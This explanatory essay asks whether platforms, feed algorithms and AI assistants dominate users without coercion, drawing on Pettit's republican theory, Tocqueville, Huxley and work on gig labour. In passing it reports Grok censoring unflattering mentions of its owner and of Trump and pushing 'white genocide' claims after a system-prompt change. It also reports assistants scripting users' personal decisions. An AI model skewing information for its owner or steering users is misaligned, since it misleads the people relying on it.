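# Non-violent domination by algorithms and large technology platforms, and whether people notice it

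## The claim that people can be dominated while comfortable

Some political philosophers, social scientists and AI researchers argue that the companies behind social media feeds, search engines and AI assistants can dominate their users, making them less free without threatening or hurting anyone. They say users may feel comfortable and in charge the whole time. This worry is much older than computers. It is easy to doubt, because the same facts fit a more ordinary explanation, that companies offer useful services and people like them.

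### An ordinary day

Ruth, an invented example, runs the front desk of a dental practice. At seven she opens a social media app and scrolls past a friend's new baby, an argument about a bus lane and a video on back pain. Her own back hurts, so at lunch she types a question into the search engine that came with her phone. She reads two results and books a physiotherapist recommended by one of them. In the evening she tells an AI assistant about a job offer in another city. It lists considerations on each side and gently advises against the move. Ruth asks it to draft a refusal, changes one word, sends it and goes to bed pleased.

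The app and the search engine are platforms, services that many people use to find information, goods, work or each other, on terms the owner sets. A feed algorithm, software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order, put the baby and the bus lane at the top of Ruth's screen and left other posts out. The search engine was her default, the option that applies when a person makes no choice. An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that answers, advises, drafts or acts for a user. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, groups all of these as "algorithmic intermediaries", go-betweens that carry communication and action from one person to another. Unlike a telephone wire, which is passive, the systems Lazar describes monitor what passes through them and can change it in real time, so they partly make the relationships they carry.

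Ruth may have lost nothing. Nobody forced her, nothing she read was false, and she got what she asked for. But overnight, the app's owner could have decided to show less local politics, the search company could have changed which clinics come first, and the assistant's developer could have made its advice a little more cautious. Ruth might then have had a different day, and it would have felt the same to her. Much of the dispute is about whether it matters that somebody could do this, even if nobody does.

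Coercion, interference, influence and control are different things. Coercion means making a person do something by force or threat of harm. Interference is broader. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts an agent as interfering when it removes, replaces or misrepresents one of a person's options, or credibly threatens to. Influence is broader still and covers any effect one agent has on what another believes or chooses, including the effect of a friend's good advice. Control is the ability to determine what someone chooses.

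Ruth's assistant influenced her, but nobody coerced her. Interference would require, for example, a search company pushing a clinic far down its results to punish it, or a developer making the assistant misdescribe the job offer. Control is the hardest of the four to judge. A developer who can shift the decisions of a million users by a few percent has a great deal of power over them as a group, but may still be unable to predict what Ruth will do.

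### Older pictures of comfortable unfreedom

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French political writer, described a pleasant kind of servitude in *Democracy in America* in 1840. He predicted that despotism in democratic nations would be milder than that of the Roman emperors and would reach further into daily life, and he admitted that he had no name for it. He pictured a crowd of equal, isolated people busy with small pleasures, governed by a power that guards their security, foresees their needs and manages their affairs. This power would resemble a parent's if it prepared people for adulthood, but it keeps them children. It seldom uses force: "The will of man is not shattered, but softened, bent, and guided".

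Tocqueville was inclined to think freedom more necessary in small matters than in great ones, because subjection in small matters comes up every day. It never provokes a revolt, but it wears away people's habit of deciding for themselves. He didn't expect elections to repair this, since people who have stopped running their own affairs will choose their rulers badly.

The passage fits feeds and assistants only loosely, because Tocqueville was writing about an elected state that regulates even inheritance, which no platform does. A critic of platforms could still fairly cite his remark that the worst form of all would be one where all these powers fall to a person or body that answers to nobody. It is also unclear whether the servitude he describes has a master. Halikias (2025), in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination*, reads him as describing the combined pressure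 of public opinion, the market and the administrative state, and as tracing it to the love of equality rather than to any new elite. If that reading is right, breaking up every large technology company could leave most of what Tocqueville feared in place.

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) imagines a World State, run by Controllers, that grows its citizens in bottles, conditions them from infancy for their caste and hands out a drug, soma, for bad moods. In chapter 16, Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, defends the system to a visitor who hates it. He says people are happy because "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get", though he grants that they have had to give up Shakespeare and most of science. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which the Controllers gave Cyprus to 22,000 members of the highest caste and let them govern themselves.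 Within six years they had a civil war, and after 19,000 deaths the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

As an argument about welfare, this has some merit, at least within the novel. But it doesn't change the fact that Mond makes the laws and can break them with impunity, as he cheerfully tells his guests.

In his 1946 foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley wrote that a really efficient totalitarian state would not have to coerce its subjects, "because they love their servitude". He also thought that propagandists had achieved more by keeping quiet about awkward facts than by eloquence, which is closer to what a ranking algorithm does than the novel's conditioning of embryos in bottles. But the differences are large. Huxley's Controllers know exactly what they are doing, whereas a company that ranks posts to sell advertising need not have any opinion about what its users should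 want. The Controllers also keep force in reserve. When one character panics at the prospect of exile to an island, three footmen carry him out and sedate him.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse also saw this condition in the rich democracies of his day, which he described in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) as "a comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". He distinguishes true needs from false ones, which particular social interests impose on people and which perpetuate toil and injustice. He considers most of the desire to relax and consume as advertisements suggest a false need. Satisfying it may be delightful, but it keeps people from becoming aware of their servitude, which they must do before they can free themselves.

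Marcuse recognized the problem of who gets to decide that somebody else's need is false. He answered that people must decide for themselves, but only once they are free to give their own answer, and that no tribunal may decide for them in the meantime. This means that nobody can decide for now. To the objection that he overrates the power of the media, he replied that people are already conditioned when they come to radio and television, but this makes the media a smaller part of the explanation. His theory also has trouble describing a person who is both free and content, because it treats contentment as the mark of successful control.

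### The argument in five premises

The argument about platforms can do without a list of false needs. It goes like this:

1. A few owners can change at will the systems through which people choose.
2. Such power is domination even when its holders use it kindly or leave it unused.
3. Real benefits, and the cost of leaving, keep people in.
4. The systems shape what people want and believe, and how far people rely on them.
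5. People mostly cannot notice this from the inside.

Contentment is therefore no proof of freedom, and anyone who wants to find the loss has to look for it from outside.

The closest scholarly statement is *Digital Domination*, by the political theorist Matthew Hamilton (2025), which defends something like the first four premises for social media feeds and targeted advertising. To illustrate the owners' power, Hamilton cites press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, rejected proposals to limit the spread of incendiary posts for fear of hurting the business. Users had no say in the decision. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) extends the point to AI assistants. Radsch's clearest example is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. She adds that no law requires an assistant's maker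 to be loyal to the person using it.

The words "at will" are the weak point in this argument. Hamilton himself lists some checks on owners, including the European Union's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act and the "Not Interested" buttons on many feeds. How tightly an owner is checked depends on where the user lives, and legislators can change it.

The claim that unused power still dominates comes from Pettit, who defines domination as being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent uses it. Hamilton gives the example of a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window, so that advertisements for rings won't follow him onto other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what an advertising system might do, and he has no way to tell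 it to stop. Hamilton concedes that the stakes are tiny. People also change their behaviour because of rain, so the example shows domination only if it matters that a company holds the power. The shopper also knows what he is avoiding, so he is a poor example of the claim that people don't notice domination.

The usual explanation for why people don't quit is that platforms offer real benefits and are hard to leave. Hamilton makes the less familiar point that a person who deletes every account still lives with the politicians and laws that other people, influenced by their feeds, voted for.

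Ruth's one-word edit is a plausible example of shaping. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found cases where assistants wrote complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appeared to carry out verbatim. These cases don't establish how often this happens. The evidence on feeds is mixed, and Hamilton accepts that recent research dispels at least some of the fears about them.

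The claim that people can't notice has the least support so far. Zalmanson (2025), who studies algorithmic culture, describes an "illusion of mastery" in which people believe they command a perfect digital servant while they hand control over their choices to whoever runs it. This is an expert's forecast without measurements. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) introduces a more exact term, "preference inversion", for when a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided to the required standard, and discounts or denies the loss. A person who keeps the skill, or who knows what they have given up, is delegating rationally. By this standard, Ruth is delegating rationally if she could still have written her own refusal. The definition is useful because researchers can test for the lost skill by taking the assistant away.

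### Taking some premises without the others

Only the premise about unused power is entirely conceptual, so no experiment could refute it. People who reject it hold a different view of freedom, on which a person is unfree only when somebody actually interferes with them. The other four premises are mainly empirical, though two also depend on how a term is defined. "At will" requires a standard for what counts as a check, and "shape" requires a distinction between shaping people and persuading them.

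The premises also support the conclusion in different ways. If domination consists in someone else's power, then a happy person under that power is still dominated, and the first half of the conclusion follows without any evidence about feeds. Pettit allows for people who learn only afterwards that somebody had such power over them. The premise about shaping also supports the first half, because contentment reflects how well a person's wants match what they receive, and a good match means less when the supplier helped shape those wants. Unnoticeability matters for the second half, because if people could reliably tell, it would be enough to ask them. Contentment isn't evidence of unfreedom either, so Ruth's good mood doesn't settle whether she is free.

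Some writers agree that the technology shapes people but are less concerned with who owns it. *Greatness and the Machine*, a Cosmos Institute essay applying Tocqueville to AI, treats ownership of the models as a real but secondary question and argues that the danger is the loss of habits of judgment. On this view, a model that nobody owned could do the same damage. The essay's invented journalist, Elena, begins by having an assistant summarise documents and ends up following a track she didn't choose, even though she "has never felt more like she's thinking for herself".

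Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, goes further by supposing an AI that acts entirely in people's interests. He expects them to lose their autonomy anyway, much as an adult does under a conservatorship, where a guardian makes the decisions. Krook recalls that defenders of American slavery claimed the slaves were happy, and he answers that a captive's happiness isn't real. That answer would weaken the argument about platforms, because Ruth's pleasure is presumably real. The history does show that the people vouching for the slaves' happiness were the ones who profited from slavery, though it doesn't support comparing slavery to a phone app.

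Others accept the premise about power but not the whole argument. Hamilton thinks that being able to steer what people believe would be enough for companies to dominate them, even if the fears about radicalisation turned out to be wrong. He also discusses two philosophers, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms might reduce domination, since software has no will of its own and can replace an official's whims. The software's lack of a will doesn't affect the first premise, which is about owners. Replacing officials' whims could well reduce domination at a benefits office or a bank, though Sparks and Jayaram add the condition that citizens can contest the results. Lazar also accepts that algorithmic intermediaries govern people, but he denies that this power must be abolished. He thinks someone can exercise it properly, given justified ends, legitimate procedures and the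 authority to use it.

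## Domination as unchecked power, used or unused

Nearly everyone could hurt somebody, so the claim that unused power can dominate people must specify precisely which power counts. Pettit (2010) writes that an agent dominates a person to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the person is in a position to make. This definition appears in *Liberdade como antipoder*, the Portuguese edition of his 1996 essay "Freedom as Antipower".

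### Pettit's formula

Pettit defines interference as a more or less deliberate attempt to make someone's choice worse. Accidents, bribes and rewards don't count, but keeping an option off the agenda does, and even an omission can. For example, a pharmacist interferes with a patient by refusing for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine, or by agreeing to sell it only at an extortionate price. Interference needn't be wrong. Someone who deliberately occupies the only phone box to stop another person from making a call interferes, even though he has every right to stand there.

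The pharmacist makes the choice worse compared with a normal sale at a normal price. The normal case is harder to identify for a search engine or a feed, since some result has to come first. If Ruth's search engine moves a clinic from second place to fortieth, the company may have made her choice worse, or it may just have changed its mind about how to rank clinics. One reasonable baseline is what the company tells people it is doing. If it promises to rank by relevance and demotes the clinic out of spite, it misrepresents her options. A feed that holds people's attention with videos they enjoy more is, to that extent, only offering a reward. Much of what critics dislike about feeds is this kind of reward.

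The capacity to interfere has to be ready for use. Pettit illustrates this with the old joke about a man who, asked whether he plays the piano, says he doesn't know because he has never tried. Strangers who would have to organise before they could interfere don't yet dominate anyone.

An agent can interfere "with impunity" if the victim can't retaliate, nobody punishes it, and it doesn't have to justify itself to anyone. It can interfere "at will" if it can start whenever it likes. Pettit thinks few people have ever held such power in full, apart from some slave owners and despots. Most of his examples involve partial power, like that of a husband who can beat his wife and expect at most some disapproval from the neighbours. Domination therefore comes in degrees. A platform owner who has to reckon with a regulator or a hostile press dominates less than one who doesn't, but may still dominate.

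Dominating power also covers only some choices. In his 2026 paper, Pettit adds that domination becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as communicating, associating with others, moving house or making contracts. He expects the list of these liberties to change with technology and culture. A music app that picks the next song has power over a trivial choice. Ruth's search engine influences which practitioner treats her back, and her feed is how she hears from friends and about the local council, so both have power over choices closer to the basic liberties.

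How the relationship began doesn't affect whether it is domination. Pettit points out that people who thought of freedom this way rejected slave contracts, even ones signed willingly and for some gain, because the signature leaves the master with the same power. Ruth ticked a box when she opened her account, which shows that nobody forced her to join but doesn't limit what the owner can do to her afterwards.

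### The kind master

The standard example of unused power is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. In Persuasion, an online magazine, Pettit makes the master gullible as well, so that the slave can easily outwit him. This slave does almost exactly as he likes, but the Romans still called him unfree because he had a master.

Pettit's modern version is an employer who can fire a worker for speaking for or against the government. At election time the employer lets the staff say what they want. The worker speaks and isn't punished, but only with permission that the employer could have withheld. The loss may be easier to see in how dependence affects people's behavior. Pettit quotes republican writers who complained that it breeds flattery, and Mary Wollstonecraft, who thought that wives became cunning because they had to manage their husbands. Likewise, a worker who never loses the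 job may have spent years being careful.

In the 1996 essay, Pettit allows that a master who accepts a code of honour, and accepts that others may rebuke him for breaking it, dominates somewhat less than one who merely happens to be harmless. As Simpson (2017) reports in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Pettit later took the stricter view that only an outside check removes the domination. Even a master who sincerely believes that interference is wrong might act against that belief out of weakness or malice. The two positions are compatible if domination depends on whether other people can hold the master to his code. A company's published principles for its AI assistant give users some protection if users can make the company keep to them, but if the company can rewrite them whenever it likes, they only describe its current intentions.

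Interference without domination is also possible. Simpson retells an example of Pettit's in which a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes, but on his terms. A time limit that Ruth sets on her own scrolling works the same way, but the same limit would not be on her terms if the app's owner imposed it for her own good.

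Since nobody can have total protection, republicans need some idea of how much is enough. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, use what they call the eyeball test. People have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without any reason for fear or deference that comes from the others' power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have such a reason rather than on how they feel, since a timid person may fear someone harmless and a brave person may defy a tyrant. Deferring to a colleague in the hope of a pay rise does not by itself fail the test, because the reason for deference is not the colleague's power to interfere.

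Ruth isn't afraid of the people who own her feed and will never meet them. This could be because she is well protected or because she has never thought about their power, and her calm looks the same either way. An activist who words every post to avoid losing an account has a clearer reason to defer. Ruth would probably lose a stream of baby photographs at worst, so the test is harder to apply to her than to people like the activist.

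### Who has to know

In most cases of domination, everyone involved knows about it. Pettit explains that people badly want to know who has power over them, and that the usual sources of power, such as muscle, money and office, are easy to see. His one exception is when a person or group can manipulate others from behind the scenes, because that power may never become common knowledge. He wrote this in 1996, but algorithmic feeds fit the exception well.

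Pettit draws this distinction more sharply in his 2026 paper, where he says that people can be dominated without knowing it, but a dominator must know that it can interfere. An agent that is unaware of its material means to interfere can't do so at will, so Pettit says it lacks the power.

He develops this asymmetry in a dispute with the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper complaint is subordination, or being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. In Pettit's account of Kolodny's view, one person can subordinate another by having dominating power over them, by having more power in general, or by enjoying more regard for no good reason. But this happens only if the difference registers with those involved, either because the stronger party exercises the power or welcomes having it, or because the weaker party submits, for example by feeling afraid or grateful. Kolodny thinks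 only individual people can subordinate one another, since he considers it a category mistake to rank a person below a company. He also finds an inequality less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if people can easily escape it.

Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* illustrates the difference. Law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if subordination were the whole problem, Torvald could have solved it by having goodwill and regretting his legal power. Pettit thinks Nora needs a change in the law. He adds that Kolodny's view makes it partly Nora's job to stop feeling submissive, which seems a lot to ask of her. Pettit is a party to this dispute, but he grants that Kolodny also finds something objectionable in being exposed to an alien power, though Kolodny thinks inferiority is worse.

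This disagreement matters a lot for platforms. If Ruth feels no fear or gratitude towards anyone at the search company, and the company isn't a person, she isn't subordinate to it. Only Pettit's concept allows that someone can be comfortable and unaware but still unfree. A reader who objects to slavery mainly because it degrades people has good reason to doubt that anything comparable has happened to Ruth.

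### Whether software can dominate

Pettit insists in his 1996 essay that a dominator is always an agent, never just a system or a network, though companies and other groups count as agents. This seems to rule out the feed algorithm. That is less clear under his 2026 paper, which describes an agent as any system that can reliably bring about a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He uses this description to distinguish two kinds of group agent. A local council works out how to keep the public safe in whatever situation arises, while a team of lifeguards follows ready-made plans for a few kinds of emergency. The gap between the lifeguards and software that pursues watch time across a billion different users, guided by a model of each, is not obviously larger than the gap between the two groups.

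The requirement that a dominator be aware of its power is a better reason not to count the software as one. A ranking system isn't aware that it could ruin a clinic, but its owner is, and can order the change that would do so. An AI assistant that makes plans and can describe its own influence over users would be a harder case, which Pettit's paper doesn't settle.

In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) use the term "algorithmic domination" for cases where a person is subject to a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines at least part of how that power operates, with no human to interpret the algorithm's instructions. In the cases they study, the owners and managers collectively dominate, and the algorithm is their instrument. They suggest that a platform owned by its workers might use similar software without dominating anyone.

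A company can gain power over its users by learning what its product does to them. Suppose a feed makes some teenagers miserable and nobody at the company has noticed. The company has some power over its users because it knows it can remove and reorder posts, but it can't choose to make teenagers miserable by a method it hasn't discovered. If its researchers then find the effect, it gains that power, even if it never changes the feed. This may seem to treat ignorance as a virtue, but less so if domination is one complaint among several and negligence is another.

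So-called radical republicans think that this focus on owners overlooks people's dependence on a whole group of them. Muldoon and Raekstad draw on nineteenth-century labour reformers, who argued that workers who own nothing must work for some employer, even if they are free to leave any particular one. Similarly, people may depend on a small group of platforms because everyone else uses them. Governments may depend on them too, as when several European states built their Covid-19 contact-tracing apps on technology from Apple and Google. Replacing one owner with a nicer one would leave that dependence unchanged.

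The political theorist Frank Lovett has defended the narrower view, that domination needs a dominator, with a story about an island where a few masters hold many slaves. The masters repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may be hungry and ill, but nobody dominates them any more. The story makes the view plausible, but it doesn't show that removing the masters is the best remedy, because new masters may arrive if the laws and customs that gave the old ones power survive. Lovett and Pettit accept that dominators usually get their power from social structures, and say that these structures dominate in a derived sense.

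### Speech and work on platforms

Ugur Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination: Social Media and Contestatory Democracy*, applies Pettit's definition to political speech. Social media companies remove posts and suspend accounts under rules about things like hate speech. People disagree about what these terms cover, so the companies' own moderators decide. Aytac mentions Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston nonprofit whose account Twitter suspended after it posted support for the Black Lives Matter movement. His argument doesn't depend on whether this or any other decision was right. Citizens who want to challenge a government need a large audience, and they need the companies' permission to reach it. Aytac calls this quasi-public domination, because a private firm holds the power but people are subject to it as citizens.

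Aytac thinks that ranking gives companies a similar power even when they censor nothing. People can reason patiently with their opponents, fight them, or do some of both, and a feed that promotes outrage makes patient reasoning harder. He objects to the company controlling how hard each option is. He would object just as much to a feed that made it very hard for people who already agree to talk to each other, since this would hinder citizens who want to band together for a fight.

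This point is less convincing than the one about suspended accounts. Pettit's notion of interference requires an intent to make someone's choice worse, which a company that maximises clicks doesn't have, and the evidence that feeds drive people into hostile camps is mixed, as Aytac himself says. The claim about capacity still holds, because the company could deliberately bury one side of an argument and knows that it could.

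An obvious objection is that social media gave ordinary people a public voice they never had before. Aytac agrees, but compares these users to someone who takes out a loan. The loan gives the borrower new options, but it may also give the lender the power to interfere with them.

People who depend on a system's results may have less say over it than the people who use it. In *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022), the philosopher Jonne Maas distinguishes a system's developers, its users and the end-users who depend on its results. She argues that end-users are open to domination by developers and users whom they can't hold to account. Her example is software that predicts risks. The physiotherapist in Ruth's search results is in a comparable position. He could lose his practice if his ranking drops, and he can appeal only to the company that caused the drop.

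Gig work, in which a company hands out short tasks through an app to people it treats as independent contractors, fits the definition more closely than social media. Uber and the food delivery company Deliveroo advertise freedom and flexible hours. Muldoon and Raekstad answer that the bosses keep the powers that matter, because they control what workers know, decide who does which task and how, and judge, reward and punish the results. The app lets them do this in finer detail than a human supervisor could. Following Pettit, Muldoon and Raekstad count any penalty on an option, however small, as interference, because the worker no longer has the original choice.

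Uber pays more at busy times, and drivers chase the higher fares, often while earning less than the minimum wage. Whether this counts as interference again depends on the baseline. If the ordinary fare is fair, the extra money is a reward, which isn't interference, but if the ordinary fare is too low to live on, refusing the busy hours carries a penalty. It is clearer that Uber sets both fares and can change them without asking the drivers.

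Workers in the studies that Muldoon and Raekstad review enjoy choosing when to log on. In *Gigification*, Wray (2025) quotes Shaf Hussain, a food courier in London, who says that gig work comes with no rights and that the companies control him, but also that he doubts he could ever work for someone again. "I've not got any human boss on me," he explains. The independence he values is real, but by Roman standards he still has a boss, and he knows it. His case therefore supports the claim that people can prefer domination to the alternatives, but not the claim that they can't notice it.

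### What owners can change

Mark Zuckerberg's refusal to limit incendiary posts and Grok's brief protection of Elon Musk and Donald Trump are two documented uses of an owner's discretion. A more blatant one came in February 2023, a few months after Musk bought Twitter. The newsletter Platformer reported that after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Biden, engineers changed the ranking code to boost Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. Users then saw many of his posts when they opened the app. They complained, but they had no vote on the change and no way to appeal it.

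In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any conversation, and promised to publish these prompts from then on. If that account is correct, whoever made the change broke the company's rules. But the incident also showed that altering what a chatbot tells all its users takes little work, and xAI itself needs nobody's authorisation to do it. Publishing the prompts is a modest check, because outsiders can now see some changes and object to them.

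Both cases are evidence for the premise about power, though neither shows that any single user's choices changed very much. A definition that counts unused power needs only that premise. Under such a definition, a company's governance structure is also relevant evidence, even if the company has never done anything objectionable with it. When Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, filed to go public in October 2026, it set out a structure that leaves public shareholders with almost no control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that a trust whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board, and that a single share held through a company of the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

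The trust is a real check on the founders, and more than many companies have. But by Pettit's standard it matters who can use a check, and people who rely on Claude don't choose the trustees and can't remove them. They are better off than people subject to one unconstrained owner, but they still depend on the goodwill of people who don't answer to them. Aytac raises the same problem with Facebook's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about posts but exists because the company chose to set it up.

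### Objections to counting unused power

Many people first object that a kind master's unused power harms nobody. This is correct if harm means harm to welfare, and Pettit doesn't need to deny it. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view of freedom as the absence of interference, have a subtler reply. They argue that their view can explain why the slave is unfree without a separate idea of domination, because his master would interfere if he stopped behaving submissively, so some courses of action are already closed to him.

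Pettit answers the general worry about mere possibilities by distinguishing between the possibility that somebody will come to have power over you and an actual person having that power now. In both cases, you should worry about interference in proportion to how likely it is. But you have a further ground for complaint only when someone already has the power, and that ground remains however unlikely they are to use it.

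The two camps disagree most clearly about a master who would never interfere, whatever the slave did. Some people will feel that such a slave lacks only formal freedom, and others that formal freedom is what matters. No argument here seems likely to persuade someone who firmly holds either view. The disagreement matters less for feeds than for imaginary masters, because owners do change rankings and some have done so for their own convenience. It matters more for a company with a clean record, whose power Carter and Kramer could accept but Pettit could not.

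A more practical objection is that competitors and the law already restrain platforms. Aytac replies that users who leave a platform lose their audience there, and that laws against hate speech or incitement still leave the company to interpret those terms. A company threatened with fines for removing too little may remove too much, and technology changes faster than legislation. These points show that platforms keep some discretion, but not how much. Domination has degrees, so a platform under a strict and active regulator could dominate its users only slightly, and a blanket statement that platforms dominate people hides this.

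Others accept that platforms have this power but doubt that it amounts to much, since a suspended user can often open another account. Aytac responds with the idea of micro-domination, in which many small powers add up to a serious one. When Facebook removed photographs of breastfeeding under its ban on nudity, each removal was a minor annoyance, but thousands of them may have reinforced old norms about what women may show in public. This example is better evidence of domination over a society than over any one person in it.

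Seth Lazar and the philosopher Claire Benn make that difference central in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022). They examine the usual complaints about systems that use people's data to shape their behaviour, which are that these systems invade privacy, exploit people and manipulate them. They find each complaint stronger when it concerns the structure of power a company creates than when it concerns what the company does to an individual. They conclude that the real problem is legitimacy. Their argument is a reason to hesitate before saying that Ruth, in particular, has been gravely wronged by her search engine. It weakens the premise that owners hold unchecked power less, because Benn and Lazar's own conclusion depends on something very like that premise.

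### Whether everyone is dominated all the time

Simpson argues that Pettit's idea implies far too much. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. The slave does as he likes, but only because no two of them decide to stop him, and he would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Simpson says that if one kind master dominates his slave, these three dominate theirs too.

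He then describes a Dalit, a member of the group that India's caste system treats as untouchable, drawing water from a well that higher castes also use. The man is strong, carries a knife and could fight off any single attacker. Everyone in the village has come to reject caste, and he pumps water without thinking about danger. But only their convictions restrain the villagers, and Pettit has said that a master's convictions aren't enough to prevent domination, so the man is still dominated. By the same argument, everybody who lives among other people is dominated, including presidents and generals. If everyone were equally unfree in this sense, the concept would be useless for criticising platform owners.

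Lovett and Pettit reply that a group that could form doesn't yet have the power to do anything. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two of her neighbours would each like to attack her but would need the other's help. Neither knows about the other, and asking around would be risky. To act together, they would need a shared wish, a common awareness of it, and a plan that both can see. As long as they lack the awareness and the plan, the woman faces at most a risk that somebody will come to dominate her.

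Some groups meet these conditions before anyone acts. If a Black customer walked into a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century, each white person there might know that the others would back anyone who told the customer to leave. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team, and say that it dominates even if nobody tells the customer to leave.

The reply spares the theory absurd conclusions about the park and the well, but it is less convincing about the three masters. They could agree on a plan in five minutes, and Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear them, yet deny that they dominate him until the conditions are in place. This leaves only a slight difference between freedom and its absence. A platform company clearly has the ability to act that the jogger's neighbours lack, because its executives give orders,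 its engineers carry them out and its software delivers the result to every user by the evening.

The users are in the neighbours' position. They vastly outnumber the owners and could restrain them by leaving together or refusing to post, but only if enough of them know that the others are willing and can see how to begin. Aytac worries about this when he considers letting each user choose a personal ranking algorithm. This would take some power from the company, but it might also scatter people's attention so widely that they lose the common awareness they need to act together.

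## The gilded cage, where benefits are real and leaving is costly

Users can't vote out a platform's owner, but they can leave, and if they all left, the owner would have nobody to dominate. Most people stay because, the argument goes, the benefits are real and leaving is hard. Critics often call this combination a gilded cage. The image is older than social media, and a prominent recent use of the phrase is in a book about Chinese industrial policy.

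### Cages for workers, industries and customers

The German sociologist Max Weber ended *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05) with the image known in English as the iron cage. He thought the Puritans had chosen a life of disciplined work for religious reasons, and later generations had to live the same way whether they believed or not, because the modern economy left them little alternative. The phrase comes from Talcott Parsons's 1930 translation, and the German is closer to "a casing as hard as steel". Nobody owns this cage, and employers are inside it with everyone else, because a manufacturer who stops competing goes out of business.

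Chen Yun, a senior Chinese Communist Party leader in the early years of the market reforms, compared the economy to a bird and state planning to its cage. The Harvard sociologist Ya-Wen Lei (2023) updates this metaphor in *The Gilded Cage*. She told Arlo Jay (2024), in *Ya-Wen Lei on her book "The Gilded Cage"*, that officials wanted the bird to grow but not fly away, and that from the mid-2000s they tried to manage the economy scientifically. Some local governments calculated output per unit of land before deciding what kind of business could use it. They also set standards for who could settle locally and send their children to public school, and workers collected useless certificates to improve their scores.

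Internet companies were among those the government favoured. Officials regulated them lightly until they grew powerful enough to worry the government, and then cracked down. Lei's cage therefore has technology companies inside it and the state outside, whereas critics of platforms see the company as the keeper and the customer as the captive. Many people in her cage also get very few of the benefits. She says that workers replaced by robots can only rely on the government's mercy, which isn't reliable. That is close to the republican complaint about depending on a master's goodwill, but it isn't evidence that comfort makes people stop wanting to leave.

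### Four conditions

The consumer sense of the phrase needs its own definition. Here, a gilded cage is an arrangement that meets four conditions:

1. It gives a person real benefits.
2. Leaving it is costly.
3. Somebody else controls it.
4. Its benefits weaken the wish to leave.

The exit cost is whatever a person loses by leaving, including contacts, data, habits and skills. All four conditions come in degrees, so some gilded cages confine people more than others.

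A service that is merely convenient is easy to leave. Someone who buys milk at the corner shop every day could go to the supermarket tomorrow and lose only ten minutes. Lock-in makes a service hard to leave, but the people using it aren't content to stay. A man who hates his gym but has eighteen months left on the contract wants to leave as much as ever, and will say so if asked.

Addiction differs from a gilded cage, though the two can look alike because an addict keeps coming back and suffers when he stops. Addiction doesn't require a controller (a man who grows his own tobacco can be addicted to it), the addict may have long since stopped enjoying it, and many addicts badly want to quit. Paternalism differs too, because it depends on the controller acting for the person's own good, while the keeper of a gilded cage may care only about selling advertising. A father who hides his adult daughter's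 car keys for her own good is paternalistic even if she gets nothing out of it and resents him.

Freely chosen delegation is the hardest thing to tell apart from a gilded cage. A woman who hires an accountant benefits from letting someone else do the work, but she sets the task, can have the result checked, and can take her papers elsewhere. If the accountant kept her records in a code that only he could read, she would still be delegating, but she would have less and less control over the arrangement.

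A weaker wish to leave matters when one side controls the other, because the threat of leaving is one of the few checks a customer has on an owner, and contented customers don't make it. Every good thing weakens the wish to leave it. A happy marriage has real benefits and would be very hard to end, and neither spouse thinks about ending it, but if the spouses are equals, neither controls the other. The complaint about platforms is about the owner's power. A user may still be better off there than anywhere else, and in some cases staying may be worthwhile.

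### Locke's locked room

John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) contains an early test case. While a man is fast asleep, others carry him into a room with a person he has longed to see, then lock the door. He wakes, is delighted by the company and stays gladly. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man stays voluntarily. But he isn't at liberty to stay or go, because he couldn't leave if he chose to.

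The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains that Locke treats freedom as a two-way power. A person is free to leave a room only if they would succeed in leaving or staying, whichever they willed. The man in the story wants to stay and can, but he could not leave if he wanted to.

Locke's locked room easily meets the first two conditions, since the man's companion is a real benefit and he can't leave. It is less clear whether someone else controls the arrangement, because Locke doesn't say who locked the door or why. If the latch jammed by accident, the man is just as unfree in Locke's sense, but nobody dominates him and the room isn't a gilded cage. His companion does keep him from wanting to leave, but he longed to see that person before anyone carried him in, so a keeper would have exploited his wish without creating it.

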